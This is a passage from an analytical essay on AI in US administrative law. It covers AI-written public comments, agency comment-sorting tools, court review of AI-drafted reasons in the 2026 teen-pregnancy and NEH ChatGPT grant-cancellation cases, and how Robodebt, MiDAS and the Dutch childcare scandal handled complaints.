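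A real person who uses AI to write a comment may submit a clearer one, or one that cites an invented study. An invented study puts both her credibility and the rule at risk. If the agency accepts the study and cites it in the final preamble, commenters no longer have a chance to catch the fabrication before the rule is issued. Agencies therefore need to check commenters' references as carefully as their own.

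Skerry also warns of "model collapse", in which an agency's language model analyses comments less well because many of them are derivative AI text. The term normally describes how models degrade when developers train them on the output of older models, but summarising comments does not train a model. The more immediate problem is that thousands of similar comments can make an unusual one look unimportant.

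A ban on AI-written comments would probably stop more honest people than bots, and Skerry does not want one. She proposes better methods for identifying fraudulent comments. An agency could also email a random sample of commenters to ask whether they sent the comments submitted in their names. If 60 of 200 people who replied said no, the agency would know it had a serious impersonation problem, though it would learn nothing about the arguments in the comments.

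### How agencies sort comments

Agencies have begun to use AI to read public comments. Stephen Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a generative AI tool that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral towards a proposed rule. The Transportation Department uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Democracy Forward reports that the director of the Office of Personnel Management has suggested using AI to summarise comments. A bill in Congress, H.R. 67, would add AI to the tools that agencies can use to assess mass comments.

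A sorter typically groups similar comments, labels each group by topic or attitude, and summarises the arguments. Staff can then answer each argument once. This saves a lot of reading, and agencies overwhelmed by mass campaigns have few other ways to find the useful comments.

Sentiment labels are a poor way to find errors. Suppose a hospital writes, "We support this rule, but the dose in section 4 should be in micrograms, not milligrams." Labeling the comment as supportive would be correct but would leave out its most important part, the reported dosing error. An agency would do better to use the tool to find comments that allege a factual mistake, identify a missing option or attach new data, whatever the commenter thinks of the rule.

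Removing duplicates can also remove information. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, promotes a system that would identify duplicates "regardless of how they're worded" and pick out the unique comments that need a response. If it worked perfectly, it would solve the problem of 20,000 reworded letters. But if 12 people in a letter campaign added a paragraph about accidents at their own workplaces, a tool that groups letters by their main argument might put their letters with the rest. Older text-matching software would at least have shown that those letters differed from the standard one.

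Agencies cannot easily tell which significant comments a sorting tool has missed. Ascher argues that, in general, agencies should not use a language model where checking its output takes as much effort as doing the work. He is unsure whether comment review meets this standard, because staff might have to read every comment to confirm that a summary is complete. Checking a small random sample does not solve the problem. If 200 of 100,000 comments make a significant point, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about two of them, too few to show how often the tool misses such comments.

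Ascher suggests running the tool on comments from earlier rulemakings, which staff have already analysed, or checking its summaries against comments that the agency has independently identified as significant. If staff assemble 150 significant comments and the tool finds all of them, the agency can be about 95% confident that the tool misses no more than 2% of similar comments. Comments from ten years ago may not be similar enough to new ones, because they contain less AI-written text and no campaigns that reword every letter. Staff could make the test harder by hiding known points in long attachments and among thousands of near-duplicates.

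Agencies have a strong reason to run such tests, because a court may strike down a rule if the agency failed to answer a significant comment. That risk does less to protect people who cannot afford to sue.

Accurate sorting also has limits. In *Ticking the Boxes*, part of a symposium on AI and administrative law, Aida argues that the Act's procedure may rely on written text as a proxy for intellectual engagement, which no longer works well when models can read, summarise and draft with so little effort. One tool could correctly summarise the engineer's comment about the cold, and another could write a polite rejection. The agency would then have a written answer even though nobody there had thought about whether the sensor works in winter.

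### Rules without comment

The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip public comment for good cause, meaning that comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". For example, an aviation regulator that discovers a dangerous fault in an aircraft should not have to wait two months before ordering repairs. The agency may take comments after such a rule takes effect, but any error they help correct will already have been binding on people.

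In April 2025 President Trump issued a memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, that relies heavily on this exception. It directed agencies to identify rules that are unlawful under any of ten listed Supreme Court decisions, and to repeal them without comment where the exception allows. Its rationale was that comment is unnecessary when the law requires repeal anyway. That holds if the rule is plainly unlawful, but an agency that has misread the decision or the rule would be skipping the step that would have exposed its mistake.

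This is a practical concern because the administration has built AI tools to find rules to repeal. Skerry describes SweetREX, developed by associates of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which identifies parts of regulations that no statute requires. Ascher's test is whether staff can verify an output. A lawyer can check fairly quickly whether a rule conflicts with one Supreme Court decision, but confirming that no statute requires a provision is much harder, because she would have to search every law that might require it. If the tool misses such a law, its list will not show the omission.

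DOGE has since disbanded, and its goal of repealing half of all federal regulations may have been partly marketing, as Aida acknowledges. A provision that no statute requires can still be lawful, since Congress often lets agencies choose among several approaches. An agency would ordinarily have to take public comments before repealing such a provision.

An agency that does take comments can leave little time for them. The Act sets no minimum period, although a long-standing executive order recommends at least 60 days in most cases. Suppose a proposal cites 300 sources, and one analyst needs two minutes to confirm that each exists and an hour to read it. In a 30-day period with 20 working days of eight hours, she can look up all 300 and read 150. In a ten-day period with seven working days, she can still look up all 300 but read only 46. Misstated sources are therefore more likely than fabricated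 ones to go unnoticed when the comment period is short.

The analyst should not choose those 46 at random. When a federal judge found that the health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on nonexistent citations, Crosscheck observed that the fabrications appeared where the law required evidence and none was available. If that pattern is common, she should start with the findings that the agency must legally make.

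Many documents that affect people don't require public comment. The Act exempts interpretive rules and general statements of policy, which include much of what agencies call guidance. These documents are not supposed to create binding duties, but the staff who decide individual cases often follow them closely. The Act also exempts rules about grants, benefits and public loans, though some programmes, such as Medicare, have their own comment requirements. The US health department had voluntarily taken comments on many such rules since 1971, but it ended that policy in early 2025.

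For a benefit applicant, an error in guidance can matter as much as an error in a rule. Suppose an AI-drafted staff manual wrongly tells officials to count a student loan as income. Advice groups could spot the mistake if the agency published a draft for comment, which it can do even when the law does not require it. If the manual stays internal, each refused student sees only that her income was judged too high, and has to contest the decision separately without knowing about the instruction behind it.

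## Judicial review of AI-drafted agency reasoning

People whose comments an agency ignored, or who never had a chance to comment, can ask a federal court to set the agency's action aside. The usual test is arbitrary-and-capricious review, which requires agency action to be reasonable and reasonably explained, whether a person or a language model wrote the explanation. But challengers must meet several requirements before a judge considers the explanation, and each requirement prevents courts from reviewing some drafting errors.

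Two cases from 2026 involved such errors. *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, concerns federal grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. In June 2026 the department cancelled most of these grants and set conditions for new ones, in notices citing studies that appear not to exist. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) ruled on the cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants. Government employees had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel.

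### Getting a case before a judge

A challenger needs standing, which means she must show that the action has injured her or soon will, and that a court order would help. The injury has to come from the decision, not from the drafting error. A county that loses its grant can attack a false citation in the reasons, even if the citation alone did it no harm. But a researcher who discovers that a pipeline rule cites an invented study can't sue if the rule doesn't affect her. Errors in a recipient's favour also tend to escape review, because the recipient has no complaint and courts usually treat a taxpayer's interest as too general for standing.

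In the teen-pregnancy case, three of the four plaintiffs had lost grants. The department argued that they were bystanders to the new conditions because they had not applied for the new money. The court replied that they did not have to file applications bound to fail. The fourth plaintiff, a sex-education non-profit called SIECUS, could sue because it expected to lose membership dues from groups whose grants had ended. But the court repeated the Supreme Court's rule that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by paying to investigate and oppose a policy. Watchdog groups that search AI-drafted rules for errors therefore need some other injury, such as harm to a member, before they can sue over what they find.

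The action must also be final. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), it has to complete the agency's decision-making and have legal consequences. A proposed rule, an internal memo and an AI-written case summary normally fail this test on their own. A document like the MAHA report on children's health, which did not require anyone to do anything, would probably fail too. If a later decision relies on such a document, a challenger can attack the document then.

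People generally have six years to sue a federal agency after its action injures them, but many statutes allow much less. Someone denied Social Security benefits has 60 days after notice of the agency's final decision, and someone facing deportation has 30 days. A lawyer can look up a false citation in the decision the same day, so these limits hardly matter for that kind of error. They matter much more when an error comes to light only after the agency releases internal files, which took about nine months and a court order in the humanities case.

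Grant cases face a further obstacle because, under the Tucker Act, contract claims against the government for more than $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but has no general power to strike down a policy. In a 2025 emergency order about health research grants, the Supreme Court left in place a ruling against an agency's general guidance but suspended the part that reversed individual cancellations. The teen-pregnancy court similarly blocked the new policy but declined to reinstate the old grants for now. A mistaken reason may therefore be harder to challenge in one grantee's cancellation letter than in a general policy.

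### The reasons a court will accept

The modern test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, reasoning that manufacturers would mostly choose belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the administration, partly because officials had never considered requiring airbags alone.

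An agency fails the *State Farm* test if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. It also fails if its conclusion is too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. A judge may not reject a policy merely because she would have chosen another. The test covers most of the errors a draft can contain, provided that someone can prove them.

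| Drafting error | Why it could fail the test | What the challenger needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | The claim has no evidence behind it | A failed search for the source |
| Misstated source | The explanation runs counter to the evidence | The source, and somebody to read it |
| Omitted evidence or option | The agency ignored an important aspect of the problem | Proof that it mattered and, for a rule, usually that somebody raised it in comments |
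| Wrong fact about a person's case | The explanation runs counter to the evidence | Documents that the agency already had |
| Pattern across cases | The agency treated similar cases differently without explaining why | Data on many decisions |
| Stated reasons not the real ones | The explanation is a pretext | Internal documents or testimony |

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that judges may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. If a rule rests on an invented study, the agency's lawyers cannot defend it by finding a real one during the lawsuit. But the agency can try again with new reasons, which an AI drafting tool could produce in an afternoon. After losing in 1943, the Securities and Exchange Commission reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

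The teen-pregnancy ruling of 19 August 2026 applied both doctrines. Congress had provided $101 million for the programme. It reserved three-quarters of the grant money for repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation" and the rest for testing new ones. In its notices, the department required every recipient to teach abstinence and "body literacy". It defined body literacy as understanding how a healthy body works and acknowledged a "near absence" of standards for teaching it.

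The notices cited seven articles on the subject. According to a declaration filed with the plaintiffs' motion, five of the citations did not lead to the article described. Two of those articles appeared to be made up, and the other three had titles resembling those of articles in different journals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called such references a hallmark of AI-generated citations. It did not find that anyone had used AI, and it did not need to, because an unsupported claim can fail the test regardless of how it was written.

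The citations played a small part in the ruling. The court also found the department's ban on "normalizing" teenage sexual activity too vague to follow. It noted that Congress had set aside $35 million separately for abstinence education, and it criticised the department for cutting grant periods from five years to two without addressing its earlier view that a shorter period would not be enough. The plaintiffs would probably have won even if all seven articles had been real. The ruling is preliminary, and the government left much of the plaintiffs' evidence unanswered, saying it could not fully discuss the merits on an emergency timetable.

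At the hearing, the department's lawyer softened the policy, saying that not all of a programme's content had to address abstinence or body literacy. The court thought this might be sensible but refused to consider it, because it came from the lawyer rather than the agency.

### Who decided, and why

The signing official need not write the reasons herself, and courts seldom ask whether she read them. The Supreme Court came closest to asking in a series of cases about fees at the Kansas City stockyards. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), traders complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their maximum rates without hearing or reading the evidence. The Court held that "the one who decides must hear", although assistants could sift and analyse the evidence for him. The traders later questioned the Secretary under oath about how he had reached his decision. In 1941 the Court said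 that this questioning should not have happened, because courts should no more probe an official's mental processes than a judge's.

Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, assuming that officials did their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. If a decision comes with formal findings, *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) requires "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before a challenger can question the people who made it. If an official signs 60 AI-drafted refusals in an hour, that leaves one minute for each, which is too little to read a file. But each applicant sees only her own letter, which gives her no evidence against the presumption.

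Courts look behind an agency's stated reasons when there is strong evidence that those reasons are contrived. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said he had added a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents and testimony suggested that he had wanted the question from the start and then looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court sent the decision back because the law requires "genuine justifications for important decisions".

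That case concerned a false reason. An official who signs an AI-drafted explanation without reading it may have no other reason in mind, so her explanation is unconsidered rather than contrived. The 1936 *Morgan* decision suggests that signing without reading could be unlawful, at least in cases that require a hearing, but the 1941 *Morgan* decision makes it very hard to prove that an official did so.

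### How the humanities case exposed ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) normally sends grant applications through expert panels, staff and an advisory council before its chair decides. In March 2025 two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH leaders to discuss cancelling existing grants. NEH staff had already rated the grants for their connection to DEI and similar subjects. McMahon recounts that Fox gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants that the staff had marked "not applicable". His prompt asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a yes or no and a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

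ChatGPT classified a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes as DEI, with an explanation that restated the description and ended in "#DEI". It also classified a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs as DEI, as well as a project to digitise old medical books with movable paper flaps, on the ground that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Such results were likely because the prompt did not define DEI, and without a definition, most research about people relates to it to some degree.

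The format also made the answers seem easy to review. An explanation of 120 characters is about 20 words, so a reviewer could read 1,000 of them in about 80 minutes. Checking them against the applications, at half an hour each, would take 500 hours.

Nobody told Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, that ChatGPT had written some of the explanations on the list he received. He still saw that some were weak, and asked DOGE to spare the grants whose explanations showed no connection to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then sent the cancellation letters from outside the agency's email system, with McDonald's name typed as a signature. According to the letter quoted in the ruling, the grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities. The letter did not include the ChatGPT explanations, so grantees could not challenge any that were absurd.

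Two groups of scholars and writers sued in May 2025. The court temporarily blocked the cancellations that summer, before it had any details about the use of ChatGPT. The government then produced an administrative record of 27 documents, all from NEH. The documents did not explain how anyone had chosen which grants to cancel. On 18 December the court found that this was not the "whole record", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

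Four days later, McMahon (2025), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, overruled the government's objection that the plaintiffs had not shown they were entitled to material beyond the record. She ordered a search of every involved agency's files, including DOGE's, and required McDonald, Fox, Cavanaugh and another NEH official to testify. The government handed over about 3,700 more documents, which, along with the testimony, revealed the use of ChatGPT.

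On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds. She held that cancelling grants for their association with disfavoured ideas violated the First Amendment. The Washington Post's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) quotes her calling the case "a textbook example" of viewpoint discrimination. She also held that choosing which grants to cancel based on characteristics such as race and sex violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants.

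The government had argued that the AI output merely provided "context". According to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), the court understood this defence as "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT". It rejected the argument because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results. The same reasoning should apply to other AI-drafted decisions, so an agency that adopts a tool's reasons would have to defend them as its own.

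Other parts of the ruling may be less useful to future challengers. McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, because the grantees had already won and the Tucker Act might have prevented her from hearing that claim. If McDonald himself had asked ChatGPT which projects were over budget, and had cancelled grants because of its mistaken answers, none of McMahon's three grounds would clearly apply. The grantees would have to rely on *State Farm* or the terms of their grants, and perhaps go to a different court.

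Ascher also points out that such direct evidence of discriminatory intent is extremely rare. An official who types what she wants into a prompt creates a written record, which she would not do by telling a colleague in person. AI drafting could therefore make it easier to prove that an agency's reasons were contrived, provided that the agency keeps the prompts and a court orders it to produce them.

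### Whether prompts and drafts belong in the record

A reviewing court normally considers only the administrative record, meaning the documents before the agency when it decided. The argument for including AI prompts and outputs follows from how courts define that record. McMahon applied a definition that covers all materials that decision-makers considered, "directly or indirectly". An official who reads an AI summary of 5,000 comments has considered the summary. If the summary left out an engineer's warning that a brake sensor fails in the cold, it may be the only evidence that the official never saw the warning. Without the summary in the record, the presumption of regularity would lead a court to assume that she had seen the warning.

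Agencies have a serious argument for keeping this material out of the record. Courts usually exclude drafts and internal advice, as the appeals court in Washington did in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019). This lets officials discuss options frankly, and courts are supposed to judge the reasons the agency finally gave. An official might ask a chatbot to attack her own proposal, as a careful official might once have asked a colleague, and she may stop if an opposing lawyer could later read the exchange. Staff might also send a tool hundreds of messages about a single rule, all of which somebody would have to review before release.

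The need to protect frankness is weaker here than with human advisers, because embarrassment doesn't affect what a chatbot writes, though it might make the official less frank. A sensible rule would put the tool's output and the prompt in the record if the tool selected cases, supplied the reasons or summarised evidence that the official did not read, because the output then replaced something that a court would expect to see. The rule would leave out corrections to grammar.

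McMahon ordered disclosure in fairly extreme circumstances. She had 27 documents and could not tell from them how the government had chosen more than 1,400 grants. If an agency published an 80-page AI-drafted explanation and a full set of studies, its record would appear complete, and challengers would find it much harder to show that something was missing. The prompts may also be gone by the time of a challenge, especially if officials treated their AI use as "personal convenience" that creates no record.

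### Harmless errors and remedies

A challenger who proves an error may still lose. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", and the Supreme Court held in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009) that the challenger normally has to show that the error did harm. Many challenges to fabricated citations will fail on this ground because the agency also cited real sources for the same point. The challenger has a better case if the agency described the fabricated study as its strongest evidence. Under *Chenery*, the judge can rely on other support that the agency gave at the time, but not on a better study that its lawyers found later.

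An agency could protect itself by citing more sources than it needs. If one citation in 20 is false and each claim has one source, one claim in 20 has no real source. If each claim has three sources and the errors are independent, only one claim in 8,000 has no real source, although the document contains three times as many false citations. Errors probably cluster, so the actual share would be higher. But a tool can add citations in seconds, and each extra citation makes it harder to prove that a false one mattered.

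If the challenger wins, the court normally vacates the action, which removes its legal effect. It can instead send the action back and leave it in force while the agency corrects it. Under *Allied-Signal*, a 1993 appeals-court decision, the choice depends on how serious the fault is and how much disruption vacating the action would cause. A false citation may look easy to fix, which favours leaving the action in force. The agency could then look for any real study that seems to fit, as officials did when they corrected the MAHA report.

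A court victory may also come too late or restore too little. *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred the health department from carrying out its new teen-pregnancy policy until the case ends. But the grant to Hennepin County, a plaintiff, remained cancelled, so the county had to find emergency money or close its programme. King County, another plaintiff, expected three years of research to be largely wasted.

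In the humanities case, McMahon permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). She had earlier declined to order NEH to pay the grants because she believed only the Court of Federal Claims could do so, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports. One plaintiff, the historian Benjamin Holtzman, had a grant that barred him from teaching while he wrote a book, and his grant period ended eight months before the final ruling.

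### Whether existing review is enough

Ascher emphasises that arbitrary and unsupported agency action is already unlawful. If so, courts may not need a special doctrine for AI, because a decision based on a fabricated study lacks support. The teen-pregnancy case fits this view, since the plaintiffs could attack the citations without proving who or what had written them. A special rule for AI text would make courts work out the origin of each paragraph and might treat an official who invented a study herself more leniently than one who copied it from a chatbot.

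The main objection is that polished reasons can pass judicial review even if nobody considered them. Under *State Farm*, a judge asks whether the agency's explanation addresses the important issues, fits the evidence and makes sense. A language model can draft an explanation that seems to do all this for almost any policy its user specifies. Good reasons therefore no longer show that an official thought about the problem, and the same is true of agencies' answers to comments.

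Suppose two agencies issue the same rule with the same explanation. At the first, engineers spent six months on it. At the second, an official generated it in 20 minutes and signed it. A court would probably treat the two rules alike, and somebody who cares only about the quality of the published reasons may agree. The second rule is still riskier to trust, because the engineers had time to look for problems that no commenter raised and the official did not. The court mostly considers faults that challengers point out, and the challengers may have missed some.

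Lee reports a different concern from Hans van Oostrom of the University of Florida, that it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. This is a serious problem if the output is the decision, or if it is only a label, such as one saying that a comment opposes a rule. It matters less for a draft that gives reasons, because a court can compare those reasons with the evidence. Courts can't directly observe how an official reached a decision either, and since *Morgan* they have rarely tried to find out.

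Courts could reduce the problem of unread drafts without a new doctrine. A citation to a study that does not exist makes it hard to presume that anyone checked the decision. A judge could treat it as evidence against the presumption of regularity and order the agency to explain who reviewed the draft, what they read and which tool they used. Courts already demand similar explanations from lawyers who cite invented cases. Such an order would help people challenge decisions that contain obvious mistakes, but an applicant whose refusal letter looks flawless would still have no evidence that nobody read her file.

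## Whether institutions act on complaints

Suppose a drafting tool reads fortnightly payslips as weekly ones, and so calculates twice the actual income for every tenant paid fortnightly. The office refuses one of them help with her rent, and she appeals with her payslips attached. Her complaint is sound, and the office can respond in four ways.

| Response | What the office does | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
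| Ignore the complaint | Leaves the refusal in place | Nobody |
| Correct the one case | Pays the tenant who appealed | That tenant |
| Correct all similar cases | Finds the other tenants on fortnightly pay and pays them too | Everyone the error has already harmed |
| Change the process | Stops the tool from misreading payslips | Everyone who applies later |

A full correction requires an office to fix the faulty tool and repay the tenants it wrongly refused last year. An office may do only the first and leave those refusals in place, or do only the second and keep using the faulty tool.

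The formula for complaints (v × c × r) assumes that a sound complaint corrects only the complainant's own case. That assumption is reasonable for scattered mistakes by individual officials, but a drafting tool can repeat one mistake thousands of times. In the invented office with 5,000 wrong decisions a year, complaints corrected 150. If half of the 5,000 came from misread payslips, a single complaint about a misread payslip could lead the office to correct all 2,500, provided somebody looked for the other cases.

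### Correcting one case at a time

An office can correct individual cases for years without fixing the source of the error. Suppose the tool wrongly denies $2,000 each to 10,000 tenants a year. If 2% appeal and the office pays all 200 of them, it could truthfully report that it had upheld every sound complaint it received. It would have paid out $400,000 and kept the $19.6 million it owes the other 9,800 tenants. Spending $500 of staff time on each appeal would add only $100,000.

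This can happen without bad faith. The officer who hears appeals has to decide each case, and a different team usually runs the tool. She may correct 30 doubled incomes in a year without noticing that they have a common cause, especially if many AI-written complaints have left her with a backlog. A tenant with good evidence and a strong reason to press for more can also stop once she has her money. If she has gone to court, the judge may decline to rule on the tool because the dispute is over. An office that does act in bad faith can therefore try to avoid a ruling against its methods by paying anyone who seems likely to win one.

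AI drafting makes this approach quicker. A tool can write a new decision and an apology in seconds, but someone still has to search the files to find the other tenants.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, tribunal members questioned the same error in hundreds of decisions while the government kept making it. A fixed rule calculated the debts, and no language model wrote reasons for them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, documented what happened to the complaints in unusual detail.

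The scheme began in 2015 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that its central method was income averaging. The two departments that shared the scheme took a person's earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the period, and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported.

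Suppose a student earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half. Her earnings of $20,800 average $800 over 26 fortnights. The department would conclude that she earned $800 in each of the 13 fortnights for which she truthfully reported no income. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $300 (an invented rule), it would calculate an overpayment of $250 a fortnight, or $3,250 in total. It also added a 10% "recovery fee", so it would demand $3,575 that she did not owe.

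Averaging is accurate for people with a steady wage, but many people on benefits work irregular hours, and the law generally required the department to use actual fortnightly income. Before Robodebt, officers reviewed the most suspicious cases by hand and often asked employers for details. Under the scheme, the department instead asked recipients to explain the discrepancy, and raised a debt if they did not reply or it found their explanation unsatisfactory.

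An ordinary complaint system leaves errors uncorrected when people stay silent, but Robodebt also used their silence as a reason to create debts. In pilots with 2,600 recipients in 2015, about 60% did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, according to a summary of the inquiry's report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2024) released.

Officials had warnings before they began. In-house lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. An internal analysis that year found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those calculated by hand, though the summary does not give the size of the differences. Officials then removed any explicit reference to averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet ministers.

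### Who complained about Robodebt

Many people complained about robodebt. In *Don’t feel sorry for politicians & bureaucrats who facilitated unlawful robodebt scheme*, Shorten, a political opponent of the scheme, counts 19,780 internal reviews and 4,339 appeals to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Those numbers are small compared with the 381,000 people whom the government eventually repaid, roughly 88 for every tribunal appeal.

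People with expertise also complained. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with superiors in 2016 and emailed the head of her department in January 2017. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare groups, took its objections to the minister, Alan Tudge. He dealt with some practical problems but kept averaging and the requirement that recipients disprove their debts. The department added a manual step before staff applied averaging and then renamed the programme in February 2017, but the error remained.

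The government used the media to attack its critics, including some complainants, and the inquiry found that Tudge had abused his power by using information about recipients to discourage criticism. A tenant who saw this happen to somebody else would have good reason not to complain.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent complaints body, investigated the robodebt scheme in early 2017. This was one of the best chances to end the scheme, but the ombudsman relied on the two departments involved for information, and a later inquiry concluded that they had deceived the ombudsman's office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) then heard from more than 40 witnesses, including six people whom the inquiry had referred to it. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* reports that the commission found a former deputy secretary had engaged in corrupt conduct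 by misleading the ombudsman, but did not refer her for prosecution because too little of the evidence would be admissible.

### Why the tribunal's decisions did not spread

Tribunal members understood the problem long before the government admitted it. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, set aside a debt because averaged income could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He had ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions did not answer two of his questions.

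Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal made 431 first-level decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances. The department lost this argument in nearly four-fifths of these decisions. It still "felt free to reject the reasoning", according to the inquiry (quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*). The department pointed out that tribunal members did not all agree.

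The tribunal's procedure made this possible. First-level hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so the next person with an averaged debt could not cite Carney's ruling. The second level usually published its decisions, but only the department, as the losing party, had a reason to appeal to it. One reason given in a May 2018 recommendation against an appeal was that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". By accepting each defeat, the department avoided a public ruling on all the other debts.

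The department also failed to tell the tribunal about Carney's decision in later cases, as Kyrou says it should have, and nobody told its head about the adverse decisions. A manager of the appeals branch told the inquiry that 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is fewer than three decisions per person a month. The staff presumably had other work, but a few of them could have read the decisions about averaging and reported the pattern.

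According to IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), a threatened class action and a Federal Court ruling forced the government to stop raising debts solely from averaged income. It announced the change in November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's decision. The scheme ended in June 2020. The government reduced the affected debts to zero and repaid about A$746 million.

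### What carries over to AI drafting

The department's incentives are the part of this example that applies most directly to AI-drafted decisions. A benefit office with an AI drafting tool could also concede individual appeals, avoid a public ruling and continue as before, and it would have the same reason to if the errors saved it money.

Finding similar cases could be harder with a language model than with Robodebt, which applied one rule. A lawyer who showed that the rule was unlawful had an argument against every debt based on it. A language model may misread one payslip and not the next, even with the same instructions. To find everyone affected by a faulty prompt or model version, an office would need records of which prompt and version produced each letter, and would then have to check those letters for the error. Without those records, its staff might sincerely believe that the tenant's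 doubled income was an isolated mistake.

### Michigan and the Netherlands

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that compared records to detect fraud. It sent questionnaires to people whose records did not match and could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. Penalties reached four times the disputed benefits. When the state later re-examined about 22,000 fraud findings the system had made without human involvement, it reversed about 93%. Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped letting the system decide fraud cases alone later that year.

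The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused many parents of childcare-benefit fraud and demanded large repayments, sometimes over small paperwork mistakes. It used a risk-scoring model to choose some of the claims it checked. In 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensation for 232 families, but the wider scandal grew for another three years. Journalists and members of parliament kept investigating, and a parliamentary inquiry published a damning report in December 2020. The government resigned the following month.

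| Scheme | People affected | From early complaints to broad correction | What finally forced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 381,000 repaid | About four years, 2016 to 2020 | A court ruling and a class action |
| MiDAS | About 40,000 falsely accused | About two years to end fully automated findings; compensation took much longer | Lawsuits and a review of past cases |
| Dutch childcare benefits | More than 30,000 parents | About six years, 2014 to 2020 | Journalists, members of parliament and a public inquiry |

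Neither system used a language model to draft decisions. All three schemes put much of the burden of disproving an accusation on people who often lacked the documents or help they needed.

### Legislatures as responders

Members of parliament helped expose the Dutch affair, and McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to do this kind of work routinely. In *What Happens After the Alarm?*, Hall and Miler tested what makes individual legislators act by studying a 1997 fight over a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposal to tighten its limits on smog and soot.

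Hall and Miler counted the arguments that each of the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee made for or against the rule, in letters to the agency and at five hearings. They also interviewed 15 of the main lobbyists about how often they had contacted each member. In their statistical model, a member might make no arguments on one side either because she did not hold that view or because she held it but lacked the time or staff to act.

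Lobbyists mostly contacted legislators who already agreed with them. Health and environmental groups had more than twice as many contacts with allies as with uncommitted members, and industry had more than three times as many. The lobbyists supplied research and drafted questions for hearings. One recalled "panic calls" from congressional staff who needed something for their members to ask.

This help led members to make more arguments. Hall and Miler estimate that a typical environmentally minded subcommittee member would make about one argument for the rule with no contact from its supporters, and almost four after 30 contacts. For a member on the other side, the estimate rose from 2.5 arguments to about four after 30 industry contacts, and was ten higher after 80. Industry's campaign contributions had no clear effect. Hall and Miler's tests found no sign that the results arose because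 lobbyists chose members who were going to speak anyway.

The study covers one committee and one unusually prominent rule, and it measures what legislators said, not whether they influenced the agency. Industry had about twice as many contacts as the other side and the support of both subcommittee chairs, yet President Clinton approved the tighter standards in June 1997. If the result holds more widely, a complaint is more likely to get a legislator's attention when the complainant can also do some of the legislator's work. That would put a tenant with one refusal letter at a disadvantage, because she has no lobbyist to write the legislator's questions.

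Feinstein asked whether agencies change after congressional hearings. He collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies, or "infractions", from inspectors' reports, newspaper editorials and lists of problems from Congress's auditor. For each one, he recorded whether Congress held a hearing on it within a year and whether the criticism reappeared in the next year.

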